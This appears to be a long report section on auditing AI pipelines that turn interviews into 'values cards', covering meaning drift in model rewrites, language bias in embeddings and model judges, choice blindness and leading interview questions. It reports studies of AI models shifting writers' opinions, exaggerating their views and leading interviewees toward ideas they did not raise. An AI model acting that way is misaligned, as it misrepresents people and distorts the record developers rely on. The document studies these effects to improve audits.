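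The second study is better on this point because people and models revised the same drafts. In 2021, before ChatGPT, 86 university students wrote essays for or against self-driving cars, received feedback from an expert and revised their work. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts and the feedback to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku with five instructions: revise the essay generally, make minimal edits, correct the grammar, complete the essay from its first paragraph, or expand it.

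The students' revisions moved the essays' embeddings a short way in many directions. The models' revisions generally moved them further, and in much the same direction for all three models, into a region where no student's essay had been. When asked for a general revision, the models cut pronouns by 40% to 60%, while the students typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%.

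Revising an essay is supposed to change it, so the students' own revisions provide a baseline for judging whether a shift is large. They show how far a draft moves when students revise it themselves after the same feedback, and any shift beyond that is attributable to the model. In an elicitation audit, cards that people write from the interviews would provide a similar baseline, though a weaker one, because the students knew what they had meant, while someone writing a card for a stranger has to work it out.

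A model's edits can shift essays' embeddings in the same direction without changing their meaning in the same way. For example, using fewer pronouns and more nouns would shift every essay similarly even if all the arguments stayed the same. But some arguments did change. One student concluded that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so America might not be ready for them. Claude Haiku, asked to correct the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

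It is less clear how often this happens with grammar corrections. According to the paper's abstract, even grammar edits significantly alter meaning, but the effects reported in its appendix are milder. Without the expert's feedback, grammar edits moved the essays by only 0.010 to 0.013 on one embedding measure. With feedback, the shift was about three times as large, at 0.033 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.042 for GPT-5-mini. The feedback covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so a model that altered the argument may have been following the expert's advice. The "minimal" instruction is also misnamed, because the prompt told the models to rewrite the essay at a similar length. On another embedding measure, and without feedback, GPT-5-mini moved essays by 0.240 under that prompt but by 0.051 when correcting grammar.

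How much freedom the instruction gives the model therefore seems to matter a great deal. Turning a conversation into a title, a summary and a list gives the model far more freedom than correcting grammar does.

### Comparing opinions with a summary

An auditor can also compare each person's words with a model's summary of many people's opinions. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* collected 3,000 opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions, and had 18 models summarize them. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion, then rated a summary for how well it represented that opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and whether it would suit policymakers. The researchers trained a small model on these ratings and used it to score summaries from 0 to 1 against individual opinions.

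As mentioned earlier, the summaries were worse at covering the views of people who thought their view was in the minority. The size of this gap varied with the question. It reached 0.08 on tariffs, where people were either for or against, and was about 0.02 on the open question of how AI changes life. For comparison, the overall scores of the best and worst of the 18 models differed by 0.07.

The researchers also used embeddings to find opinions with unusual content. For example, one person praised tariffs for restarting conversations about race, and another used AI to help ferment kombucha. Summaries represented these unusual opinions less well too, by 0.03 to 0.04 on average. Randomly chosen groups of the same size showed a gap of only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size doesn't explain the result.

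The participants who felt they were in a minority and those with unusual opinions overlapped by less than 10%. Some of those who felt alone had written fairly ordinary things, often with phrases like "I'm not sure". An auditor who wants to know whose statements get lost should check both groups, since asking participants whether their view is unusual would miss most of the people with unusual views.

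### A worked example: duty and choice

Suppose raters score the original statements and cards of two invented groups on the scale from 0 (pure duty) to 1 (pure choice) and get these averages.

| | Original statements | Cards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.30 | 0.55 | +0.25 |
| Group B | 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| Gap between groups | 0.20 | 0.05 | −0.15 |

The pipeline moved both groups toward choice, but it moved group A two and a half times as far, which removed three-quarters of the original difference between them. An AI developer who saw only the cards would conclude that the two groups nearly agree and that one rule could serve both.

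The model could produce these results without treating group A differently. In the blending formula from the discussion of writing assistants, a pull of $\lambda = 0.75$ toward a default of $q \approx 0.63$ gives exactly these numbers for both groups. Two groups can't confirm the formula, because it has two unknowns and can fit almost any pair of results in which the gap shrinks. A third group could test it. If group C starts at 0.80, the formula predicts that its cards will average 0.675, a shift toward duty. If its cards average 0.90 instead, the model is pushing all groups toward choice rather than pulling them toward one default.

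A human baseline would change the interpretation. If people writing cards from the same interviews moved group A to 0.40 and group B to 0.55, then turning talk into cards would account for 0.10 of group A's shift and 0.05 of group B's. The model would account for the remaining 0.15 and 0.05.

The auditor also needs enough participants. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 0.30, then with 20 people per group, the difference of 0.15 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.19 and could be due to chance. With 100 per group, the margin falls to about 0.08.

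### Tools that work better in some languages

These calculations assume that the measuring tool is equally accurate for both groups. This may not be true if the groups speak different languages, such as Spanish and English or Yoruba and French.

Embeddings are uneven across languages. *AfriMTEB and AfriE5* (Uemura, Zhang and Adelani, 2025) reports that many tasks in the main multilingual test of embedding models included few or no African languages, and introduces a test covering 59 of them. Similarity scores can also depend on whether the two texts are in the same language. *Linguistic Nepotism* (2025) reports that non-English questions had higher similarity to documents in their own language than to documents in other languages. A Spanish answer may therefore look further from an English card than from a Spanish version of that card. An auditor who compared Spanish and English answers with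 English cards could find a larger $D_g$ for the Spanish speakers even without any distortion. Subtracting the usual distance between faithful translations would correct for some of this.

Many auditors prefer to use a model judge, a language model prompted to decide whether the meaning has changed between two texts. A judge can detect a "not" that barely changes an embedding. But how it interprets a concept may depend on the language. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the same model produced different stereotypes and sentiment about social groups in English and in Swahili. A model may also have different associations for *respeto* and "respect", so its assessment of the grandmother's card could depend on whether it is given her interview in Spanish or in translation.

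*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest official test of model judges, run by government AI institutes and offices, including those of Singapore, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom. The group gave two models over 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages. A third model judged whether each reply was acceptable, and human annotators then labeled the same replies. The judge's labels differed from the human labels by more than 5% in six of the ten languages.

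| Language | Labels that differed |
|---|---|
| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

The amount of training data doesn't explain this order. Japanese and French appear in the table despite having plenty of it, while Kiswahili, which has much less, doesn't appear. Most disagreements arose when the judge accepted a reply that opened with a warning but then gave harmful information. A values card could mislead a judge in a similar way if it began with the participant's own word and then listed things she never meant.

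The labels were about safety, and judging whether a card is faithful could be easier or harder than judging safety. Most languages had few annotators, so some of the differences may come from how strict individual annotators were. Vij and colleagues conclude that a model judge is a useful baseline but still needs human oversight.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, tested whether language-model judges favor English. They gave seven models a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, one in English and one in another language. When the question was in English, most of the models tended to prefer the English answer whether or not it was correct. When the question was in the other language, some models still preferred the English answer, and others almost always chose the answer in the other language. In a separate test with both answers in the same language,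 the judges' accuracy varied more between languages for the humanities and social sciences than for mathematics, so their accuracy in judging values may also depend on the language.

Yin (2026), in *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, found a different result with English and Chinese. Four judges compared a good English answer with its Chinese translation and could call a tie. They usually did, and otherwise chose the Chinese version more often. Perhaps judges prefer English mainly when they have to pick a winner and aren't sure which answer is right, though the two studies also used different models, which might explain the difference.

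Translating a comparison into Chinese, or into a mixture of Chinese and English, changed 10.7% to 14.4% of the verdicts from Yin's four judges, all of which were most accurate in English. Some of this is general instability, because swapping the order of two English answers changed 12.1% of verdicts on average. An auditor should therefore run every comparison in both orders and include some faithful translations to check whether the judge rates them as equivalent.

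Judges may also favor machine-written text. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, had GPT-4o choose between human-written text and versions of it that had been passed through machine translation. GPT-4o slightly preferred the machine versions in languages with a lot of training data, and preferred them much more strongly in languages with little. The bias may not fully carry over to judges that check for a change of meaning, because GPT-4o was choosing the better text. It would matter most when a judge compares a model's card with a person's, where it could make the human baseline look worse than it is.

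Translating everything into English before judging may be good enough for some languages. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) compared this approach with judging in the original language and found similar results for well-resourced languages but slightly different patterns in Zulu.

### Calibrating in each language

The remedy is to test the judge against human ratings in every language the audit covers. In *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings…*, Doğruöz and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used model judges and found that this often doesn't happen. Twenty-three had checked the judge against human or reference labels in at least one language, but sometimes only in English. One paper used a judge on dialogue in five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English. Eight papers had no such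 check, and three of those used judges on languages with little training data.

To calibrate a judge, the auditor draws a sample of statements and cards in each language, has at least two fluent people rate each pair, and runs the judge on the same pairs. This gives a detection rate $d$ and a false alarm rate $f$ for each language. If the judge flags a share $m$ of all the cards in that language, the estimated share that are really distorted is

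$$p = \frac{m - f}{d - f}$$

Suppose the judge flags 20% of the cards in both English and Spanish, with a false alarm rate of 5% in each. If it detects 90% of distortions in English and 60% in Spanish, then about 18% of the English cards and 27% of the Spanish cards are distorted. Comparing only the raw flag rates would make the pipeline appear to treat both groups equally.

The sample needs enough distorted cards to estimate the detection rate precisely. With 40 distorted cards, an estimate of 60% is uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way. If real distortions are rare, the auditor can add planted ones, although a judge may find those easier to spot.

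With enough human ratings, the auditor can also train a judge for the task. In the study of opinion summaries, the best general-purpose model's ratings had an average correlation of about 0.20 with people's ratings, even though everything was in English. A small model trained on 3,600 human evaluations reached about 0.48, which is still too low to rely on for any one participant.

### Distortions that are already in the transcript

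All these methods use the participant's original statement as the standard, so they can't detect distortion that entered the statement because the interviewer led the participant. Suppose the chatbot had asked the grandmother whether it was also important for the boy to feel heard, and she had politely agreed and added a sentence about listening to children. The mention of the child's own voice on her card would then have a source in her words. The embedding distance would probably shrink, and a careful rater would mark the card as faithful. An auditor who had recorded who used each phrase first might notice that the idea came from the chatbot, but the card would still score better than it did without the leading question.

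## Asking participants to endorse the rewritten value

The most obvious way to check the grandmother's card is to show it to her and ask whether it expresses what she cares about. If she says it does, she has endorsed it. She took part in the whole interview, so she may remember whether listening to children was her idea or the chatbot's.

Her yes could mean several things, though. She might recognize the card as what she meant. She might accept it as good enough, perhaps because nothing on it is wrong or because she wants to finish. Or she might prefer it to her own words, because it puts her view better or because reading it has changed her mind.

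| Kind of approval | Question that would test it | Her likely answer about "Healthy communication" |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Is this what you told the chatbot? | No |
| Acceptance | Is this good enough to submit? | Yes |
| Preference | Would you rather submit this than your own words? | Possibly |

An audit for distortion must measure recognition, while a developer deciding how a chatbot should behave might reasonably care more about preference. A general question about how well the card represents a participant mixes all three.

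### Why the participant's judgment matters

Nobody knows better than the grandmother what she meant. Even the well-matched raters in Li and colleagues' study missed most of what writers said they felt, and only the grandmother can say whether she thinks like other people in her town.

A participant can learn from a better wording of her value, since her first attempt may be a slogan or a clumsy sentence. In a survey after the American trial of Moral Graph Elicitation, 71% of participants said the process had clarified their thinking, according to the Meaning Alignment Institute. If a participant reads the card stating her rewritten value and says "I'd never have put it like that, but yes", an auditor who insisted on her original sentence would be holding her to a worse version of her view. A project should also have her permission before attributing a value to her, however accurate the card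 is.

These arguments support giving a lot of weight to a participant's rejection of the card and less to her approval, because she may know exactly what she meant and still approve the card without comparing the two carefully. If she says the card is wrong, the project shouldn't attribute it to her, regardless of an embedding model's score or a reviewer's judgment.

### Approval rates in the American trial

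Klingefjord and colleagues asked the trial's participants, "Did the values you submitted and voted for express what you care about?" Participants answered on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted 4 or 5 as agreement. The paper's main approval figure, that 89.1% felt well represented, seems to come from this question. In a separate check on merging, 95% said the card they ended up with represented them well.

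The researchers also showed each participant their own value next to two neighbors in the moral graph, one that other people had voted wiser and one they had voted less wise. When asked whether their value's position was fair, 89% said yes. In an appendix, the researchers instead write that 89% of the people whose value had lost endorsed the winning value over their own. That is a much stronger claim, because someone can consider the result fair without preferring the value that won. The researchers also told participants how others had voted when asking the question, which may have encouraged them to agree.

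Klingefjord and colleagues expected that people with strong ideological views might feel the chatbot was trying to convert them. To test this, they had a language model rate how ideological each participant's first message was, and found no link between this rating and later approval. This is mildly reassuring, but when nearly everyone answers 4 or 5, there is little variation for ideology to explain. The result would also be the same if participants approved of any reasonable card.

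For comparison, the researchers ran two exercises on Polis, an online platform where people submit short statements and vote on one another's. Each had 300 participants, representative of the United States. One repeated an earlier Anthropic exercise on rules for a chatbot, and the other used the abortion scenario, starting with 25 first replies from participants in the main trial. Moral Graph Elicitation scored higher on every relevant survey question.

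That result is good evidence that people liked the process, but little evidence that the cards were accurate. Polis leaves participants' statements in their own words, so it should have been hard to outscore if the survey measured faithfulness to what people said. People may simply prefer a conversation about their lives to voting on strangers' comments.

The wording of the main question also makes it easy to approve a distorted card, because participants rate whether the values express what they care about rather than what they said. The grandmother does care about healthy communication, so she could truthfully answer 5.

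Another result suggests that many cards had broad appeal. Klingefjord and colleagues showed participants a mixture of cards from all three scenarios and asked which ones would be wise to apply in the scenario they had chosen. Participants picked cards from their own scenario 38.2% of the time and cards from the other scenarios 38.3% of the time. The researchers take this as evidence that the values generalize. It may also mean that a card about parenting can sound good to someone thinking about abortion, in which case approval is weak evidence that the card fits that person in particular. Showing each participant a random card from the pool would have provided a baseline for the 89.1% result, which would be unimpressive if 80% felt well represented by a random card.

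The evidence on preference is weaker. The Meaning Alignment Institute's report says that people endorse the cards as a better expression of what they care about than their first responses, but it gives no figure. It also warns that satisfaction will probably fall once moral graphs have real consequences that some people dislike.

Finally, a card can be submitted without full approval, as when the chatbot treated the woman's conditional approval of "Religious Adherence" as a yes. Klingefjord and colleagues also acknowledge that all the participants were American, so these figures can't show whether people elsewhere would approve as often or for the same reasons.

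### Choice blindness

Researchers can test whether people notice errors in a record of their views by secretly changing the record. Psychologists use the term "choice blindness" for the failure to notice.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, recruited 160 people walking through a park in Sweden. Each rated 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half the participants saw general principles, and the rest saw current issues, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor email to fight crime. Some of the statements were printed on a slip of paper lightly glued to a questionnaire on a clipboard. When the participant folded the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there and uncovered statements with the opposite meaning. Someone who had agreed that email surveillance should be forbidden now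 seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted.

Participants then read three statements aloud, two of which had been reversed, and explained their ratings. To avoid misunderstandings, the experimenter also summed up each position in a question, such as "so you do agree that…?"

| Statements | Noticed at once | Said afterward that they had noticed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| General principles | 33.8% | 10.6% | 44.4% |
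| Current issues | 48.6% | 1.4% | 50.0% |

Overall, 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. People were more likely to notice a reversal if they had given a strong rating, but they still missed 31% of the reversals of the most extreme ratings. Participants who said they had strong moral opinions in general were no more likely to notice reversals than the others.

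Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, tested whether the false record changes what people think later. In two experiments, with 140 and 232 participants, a tablet moved some of their ratings of political proposals to the other side of the scale. A button for changing the rating was on the screen throughout, but participants accepted 52% of the altered ratings in one experiment and 50% in the other.

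Shortly afterward, participants rated the same proposals again. Their ratings had moved about 12 points further toward the false answers, on a 100-point scale, than their ratings of proposals whose answers the tablet had not changed. A week later, the difference was about 5 points in the first experiment and 7 in the second. These averages include the alterations that participants noticed. Where participants had accepted the alteration, over 40% of the ratings were still on the wrong side of the scale after a week.

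Half of the participants had to give reasons for the ratings they saw, and the others only had to confirm them. In the combined data, when people accepted a false rating, their views moved by about 30 points if they had given reasons and 20 if they hadn't. A week later, the shifts were about 20 and 10. This comparison is less secure than the main result, because people who gave reasons also caught slightly more of the alterations, so the two groups who accepted them may have differed. Still, it suggests that participants who explain why a card represents them may persuade themselves that it does, which is a reason to have them check the card first.

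In a similar experiment with AI-written text, *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) had 50 people choose the better of two chatbot replies and then justify the choice. In 200 cases, the page showed the reply they had rejected and labeled it as the one they had selected. Participants failed to report 91% of these swaps. That rate is likely too high for values cards, because people probably care more about their own morals than about which chatbot reply is better. Nine participants reported no swaps during the task but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterward, so any approval rate can include people who noticed a problem and said nothing.

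Many cards can therefore be distorted even when the approval rate is high. Suppose participants approve every faithful card and object to half of the distorted ones. An approval rate of 89.1% would then mean that about 22% of the cards were distorted (0.109 / 0.5). If participants objected to 90% of distorted cards, the figure would be about 12%. An auditor can't determine from the approval rate alone which estimate is closer to the truth.

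### Is a card different from a reversed rating?

A defender of the pipeline could reply that these experiments relied on tricks. People had good reason to trust a sheet they had just filled in themselves, and a sentence with one altered word is easy to misread. But a values card is openly presented as the model's attempt to summarize what the participant said, and the participant can edit it.

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, provide a good test of this reply because nothing in their study was hidden in this way. They recruited 1,501 people in the United Kingdom. For each of three political proposals, participants rated their agreement, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. An AI model then wrote another paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the participant's own paragraph. The researchers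 told participants to edit the AI's version until it reflected their opinion.

Participants edited the AI's version only 23% of the time, and most edits were minor. In 63% of cases, they preferred the AI's version to their own. Just over half of the time, they said this was because it better reflected their opinion.

But when 10,017 other people read the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved, the AI's versions made the writers seem 4.5 points more extreme, 7.8 points more confident, 9.6 points more optimistic and 3.7 points less angry on 100-point scales. Writers generally said that they wouldn't want AI to make their politics seem more extreme. Warning another 669 writers about such effects didn't reliably change how often they edited the text or preferred the AI's version.

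In a further experiment, Röttger and colleagues had software choose AI paragraphs that stayed closer to the stance of the writer's own text. This cut the exaggeration by about 55%, but writers preferred the AI's version in 49% of cases, down from 59%, probably because the more faithful paragraphs also seemed less clear and confident. A project that improved its pipeline by maximizing approval could therefore make the cards less faithful.

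Some of these writers may have been right that the AI had expressed their view better. A paragraph written quickly for a survey can understate what someone thinks, and a shift of 4.5 points is small. Even so, the study shows that people who are free to edit won't necessarily remove changes they say they don't want.

The defender's reply is therefore partly right. The rates from choice blindness experiments don't apply to cards, and most people would probably object to a card that flatly contradicted them. But the changes an audit looks for are usually subtler. "Healthy communication" doesn't contradict the grandmother, and it is pleasant to read. She also has little time to study the card, since the process takes about 15 minutes. If the software has merged her card with another, she is rating a card from somebody else's interview.

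### What happens when interviewees review a researcher's account

In member checking, a long-standing practice in qualitative research, participants review what the researcher has written about them. According to *A methodological assessment and reflection on member checking*, many regard it as one of the most powerful ways to make an interpretation trustworthy. *Optimizing qualitative methods in implementation research* disputes that it is a gold standard. Participants often can't tell whether the results are accurate, especially after the researcher has anonymized their answers, combined them with other people's and taken them out of context. Some also ask to change what they said. A merged card has all of these problems, because it is anonymous, belongs to several people and leaves out the story behind it.

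Member checks often end in near-unanimous approval. In *Origins and consequences of technology acquirement by independent-living seniors*, the researchers sent older people a summary after each of three interviews, and someone felt misinterpreted only once. Later, 25 of the 33 participants discussed the findings about themselves at home, and all 25 recognized themselves very well. The summaries may have been excellent, but the check contained no deliberate errors, so it can't show whether participants would have spotted one.

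The details of a participant's answer can be more useful than a simple yes or no. In *Women's Experiences Caring for Their Husbands' Siblings With Developmental Disabilities*, a study of Taiwanese families, seven women commented on the findings by telephone. Six said that the findings reflected their experiences. The seventh, Lisa, said that the theme of powerlessness explained why her parents-in-law had ignored her advice not to buy a mail-order bride for her brother-in-law. Lisa had clearly compared the finding with her own life. The other six may have done so too, but we can't tell from their answers.

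Giving participants a task may work better than asking for their approval. In *Navigating concurrent public health emergencies*, a study with Indigenous participants in British Columbia, six interviewees joined the researchers in analyzing the interviews. They arranged ideas with sticky notes, construction paper and markers, which led the researchers to revise concepts that didn't match participants' experiences. The study didn't compare this with an ordinary member check, but rearranging a list makes disagreement easier because participants don't have to tell the researcher she is wrong.

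### Some groups agree more readily than others

In survey research, acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of what it says. *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* describes one explanation, which is that people automatically accept a statement to understand it and only afterward reconsider whether it is true. Reconsidering takes effort, so a tired or uninterested person may skip it.

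The tendency to agree varies between groups. *Clusters of cultures* cites research that found more of it in Spain, Italy and Greece than in Germany, France and England, and notes that it is more common among older and less educated people. *Advancing Research on Racial–Ethnic Health Disparities* links it to collectivism, including in Latino, Asian and African cultures, and concludes that answers on five-point scales aren't equivalent across ethnic groups. In *The way we remember and report*, participants from sub-Saharan Africa scored higher than Western Europeans on every part of a questionnaire about cultural orientation, even a part about individualism. The researchers suspect that these participants were agreeing with the statements regardless of content.

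An auditor shouldn't assume that any particular group tends to agree with the statements it is shown. *Vicarious experiences of touch (mirror touch) in a Chinese sample* compared Chinese and Western scores on several questionnaires. The Chinese participants scored higher on some and lower on others, with no general tendency to agree.

An older Mexican woman with little schooling belongs to several groups that researchers have found to agree more often when asked. So even if Mexican participants approve of their cards as often as Americans do, the pipeline may still work less well for them.

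Asking the question in two opposite ways can reveal this. A random half of each group says whether the card expresses what they meant, and the other half says whether it changes what they meant. Let $c$ be the share of people who say yes to anything, and $p$ the share of the others who think that the card is faithful. The proportions who say yes to the two questions are

$$Y_1 = c + (1-c)\,p \qquad \text{and} \qquad Y_2 = c + (1-c)(1-p)$$

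Adding them gives $Y_1 + Y_2 = 1 + c$, so the auditor can calculate $c$ and then $p$. Here are two invented groups with the same approval rate.

| | "Expresses what I meant" | "Changes what I meant" | Say yes to anything ($c$) | Approval among the others ($p$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 88% | 22% | 10% | 87% |
| Group B | 88% | 52% | 40% | 80% |

The groups look identical on the usual question, but among people who considered the question, those in group B were less satisfied. The calculation assumes that people agree equally readily with both questions, which may not be true if "changes what I meant" sounds like a criticism of the interviewer. It also can't correct for people who consider the question and still miss a distortion.

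### Better ways to ask

An auditor can avoid much of the agreement problem by having participants choose among several versions. The grandmother could see these cards in Spanish, in random order and without titles.

| Version | What the AI should attend to |
|---|---|
| Deference | Whether the boy does what his elders ask and answers them without talking back |
| Mutual respect | Whether the boy and his elders consider each other's feelings, including the boy's own voice |
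| Healthy communication | Whether the family talks openly and calmly about problems |
| None of these | She says what the card should contain |

The participant can't agree with every version, and comparing them shows her a distinction she might not notice with only one card. The auditor should ask her two questions: which version is closest to what she told the chatbot, and which she would want an AI to follow. If she picks deference both times, "Healthy communication" is a distortion. If she picks deference first and mutual respect second, the project should record both, because the new card describes what she now prefers, not what she said.

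The versions need to be equally fluent, since the UK writers often preferred the more polished text. A person who has read the interview should write at least one of them. If the pipeline's model wrote all three, they might all contain the same mistaken assumption about families, leaving the participant with no accurate version to choose.

It also helps to ask participants what is missing. *Using qualitative Health Research methods to improve patient and public involvement* suggests asking "have I understood correctly what you intended to communicate to me?" This is a good way to ask about recognition, but a polite person can just say yes. "What did you tell the chatbot that this card leaves out?" requires a more specific answer. The grandmother might say that the card doesn't mention how the boy speaks to her. The auditor should also ask which parts of the card she never said, then check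 both answers against the transcript. Because these questions are leading, participants will sometimes complain about trivial omissions, so a complaint alone doesn't prove distortion.

She should get another chance later, in her own language. Before showing her any card, the auditor could ask again what an AI should consider when a boy won't do his homework. If she talks about obedience again, the card about communication hasn't replaced her view. The auditor can then read her original words back to her and ask about the card. A week's delay won't remove all of the card's influence, since false ratings still had some effect after a week in the Swedish experiments. Some people also won't come back. In Strandberg and colleagues' larger experiment, 32 of 264 participants missed the later session or had equipment problems.

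A participant may be reluctant to criticize the card to the people who made it, especially if they are paying her. She would find it easier to object if the interviewer came from outside the project and told her that several of the cards had turned out to be wrong.

The most direct test is to plant distortions, which also lets an auditor estimate how often participants notice them. The auditor adds one item to an otherwise faithful card for a random sample of participants. If the grandmother's card were about deference, the addition might be "whether the boy feels that the decision is fair to him". If she approves the altered card, her approval of other cards becomes weaker evidence that they are faithful. Afterward, the auditor should ask increasingly specific questions, as Hall and colleagues did: what she thought of the card, whether anything seemed odd, and finally, after revealing the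 change, whether she had noticed it. This would identify people who saw the problem but didn't mention it.

If putting a value into words partly shapes it, as Taylor argued, showing a participant a false card could change what she cares about. Strandberg and colleagues waited a week before telling participants about the false ratings because they wanted to measure lasting change, and they telephoned those who didn't return. An auditor has no such reason to wait, and should tell the participant about the alteration in the same session, before she votes on any stories or has to defend the altered card. The participant should then see the correct card and approve or change it. The auditor should leave out cards about abortion, loss of faith and similar subjects.

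Participants should also agree in advance that some cards may contain deliberate errors. This will make them more careful, so the test will overestimate how many errors people catch without a warning. A project could avoid this by giving everyone the same warning in the real elicitation, where extra care would be welcome.

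## Checking the interview questions, the merging of values and the generated stories

The moral graph can misrepresent the grandmother even if her card matches what she said, reviewers from her town approve it and she endorses it. The chatbot may have led her to say it. The merging step may have grouped her card with cards that mean something else. Or a transition story may have convinced voters that people outgrow her value. Examining the card more closely won't reveal these problems, so an auditor has to rerun a step with one thing changed and see whether the result changes.

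### What the interview questions assume

The chatbot in Moral Graph Elicitation has four ways of asking about a value, and each suits some moral outlooks better than others. The answers in the last column are invented.

| Question | Assumption | An answer that fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| What do you pay attention to in similar choices? | The participant had a choice | "There was nothing to choose. He was my father." |
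| What good thing does the rule protect? | The rule serves some further purpose | "God commands it." |
| Can you tell a story from your own life? | Values show up in personal experience | "Our family has always done it this way." |
| Whom do you admire, and what would they notice? | The admired person is an example to learn from | "I don't copy my grandfather. I obey him." |

Duties can still fit on a values card, since "whether his elders approve" is something a person can attend to. But the chatbot is instructed to treat a rule as a sign that there is more to find, so it may keep asking even when "God commands it" is a participant's whole reason. A polite participant will then probably come up with another one.

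In the abortion interview that Klingefjord and colleagues published, a woman repeated the chatbot's wording in her answers. After she described her pregnancy scare, the chatbot asked whether her feelings at the time opened up new possibilities, and she replied that they would "open up new possibilities" if she remembered to look to the Bible. It then asked whether consulting the Bible made her more confident in her decisions and more aligned with her values. She said yes to both, in nearly the same words as the question. The finished card lists feelings of "loyalty and blessing", which she never mentioned, and leaves out the sanctity of life, which she raised in her first message. One interview can't show how common such repetition is, but anyone with the chat logs could count the cases.

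The chatbot also began most of its turns by restating what she had just said, and each restatement is a small rewrite. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, a 2026 study of AI help with online posts, scored opinions from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor) before and after a model rewrote them. The rewrites systematically shifted opinions toward "in favor". *Reactive Writers* (2026) studied people using a writing assistant that suggested text for or against social media. The writers stopped searching their memories for ideas and instead evaluated and elaborated on the assistant's. Neither study involved interviews, but they suggest how a slightly wrong restatement could become the participant's next answer.

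### Evidence on AI interviewers

Researchers have only recently compared AI interviewers with human ones. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 university students to a text chat with either a person or a small open model. The interviews were all in English and were about asking for help with their studies. The researchers wrote the main questions, so the model mostly supplied follow-ups. It asked more than twice as many questions per interview as the human interviewers and collected about 65% more text.

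Two coders rated the answers from 1 to 5 for how specific they were. They found no detectable difference between human and AI interviews, but the sample was too small to rule out a gap of up to three-quarters of a point. *AInterviewer* (2026), which describes the software, gives averages of 3.8 for human interviews and 3.5 for AI ones. These results are encouraging about the amount of detail, but they don't show whether a student would have given the same account to both interviewers. The extra questions also concern an auditor, because each one could suggest an idea to the student.

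Evidence about other languages is mostly indirect. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) warns that an AI interviewer may ask shallow follow-ups or handle a change of language inconsistently. In *Mic Drop or Data Flop?*, Tirumala, Jain and colleagues (2025) reviewed AI interviewers that speak and concluded that the interviewers' follow-up questions were uneven in quality.

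Models also answer ordinary questions less well in some languages. In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026), a model judge consistently rated answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew below answers in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. To check whether the judge was just biased against Hindi, the researchers translated some answers between English and Hindi. English answers translated into Hindi still scored higher than Hindi answers translated into English. If follow-up questions are worse in Hindi too, Hindi speakers will give less detailed answers, and the model will have more gaps to fill when it writes their cards.

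The interviewer's manner may also vary with the language and the model version. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, from July 2026, analyzed 309,815 conversations with three versions of the company's model, Claude, in its 20 most common languages, controlling for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed. Claude leaned most toward warmth in Hindi and Arabic, where it affirmed people's ideas more. In English and Russian, it leaned toward rigor, challenging assumptions and asking for evidence. Among the versions, Sonnet 4.6 was warmer and Opus 4.7 was more cautious.

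These differences between versions were small compared with the variation from one conversation to the next. The conversations were also requests for help rather than interviews, and instructions to interview neutrally might reduce the differences. But their direction matters for elicitation, because an interviewer that affirms a Hindi speaker's first answer and challenges an English speaker's could leave the Hindi speaker with a slogan and the English speaker with a worked-out position, even if they started with the same view.

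### Testing the interview

The simplest precaution is to collect a free written answer before the chatbot asks anything. In the American trial, participants typed a first message, but it went straight into the chat, and many people probably kept it short. An auditor could instead give each participant a blank page and ask her to write, in her own language, what an AI should consider and why. If the grandmother writes three sentences about obedience and the boy's feelings first come up after the chatbot's sixth question, the auditor knows to check whether the chatbot's questions introduced them. Writing an answer can also make people stick to it, so a random half of the participants should skip this step.

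A change between the free answer and the interview isn't necessarily a distortion, because a good interview gets people to say more than slogans. Randomly assigning participants to models helps identify distortion, because each model then interviews a similar group. If two models ask similar groups about the same scenario, the participants' words should lean about equally toward duty or choice. In this invented example, raters score those words on the earlier scale from 0 (pure duty) to 1 (pure choice).

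| | Interviewed by model 1 | Interviewed by model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mexican participants | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| American participants | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gap between groups | 0.20 | 0.07 |

Switching models changed the Mexican average by 0.15 and the American average by only 0.02. An auditor who had used only model 2 would have concluded that the groups hardly differ. The table doesn't show which model is closer to the truth, and two models trained on similar text could be biased in the same direction. A trained human interviewer should therefore do the same job for a sample of participants.

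Language should also be randomly assigned, at least among bilingual people. In *RealityTest* (2026), a study of how people ask chatbots whether they are human, most participants whose main language was Hindi reported using AI in English, while Spanish speakers used Spanish. If participants choose the interview language themselves, the Indians who choose Hindi might well be older or more rural than those who choose English, and comparing their answers would confuse these differences with the effects of language. Even with random assignment, bilingual people may think of different things in each language. Having a human interviewer work in both languages would help separate this effect from the model's influence.

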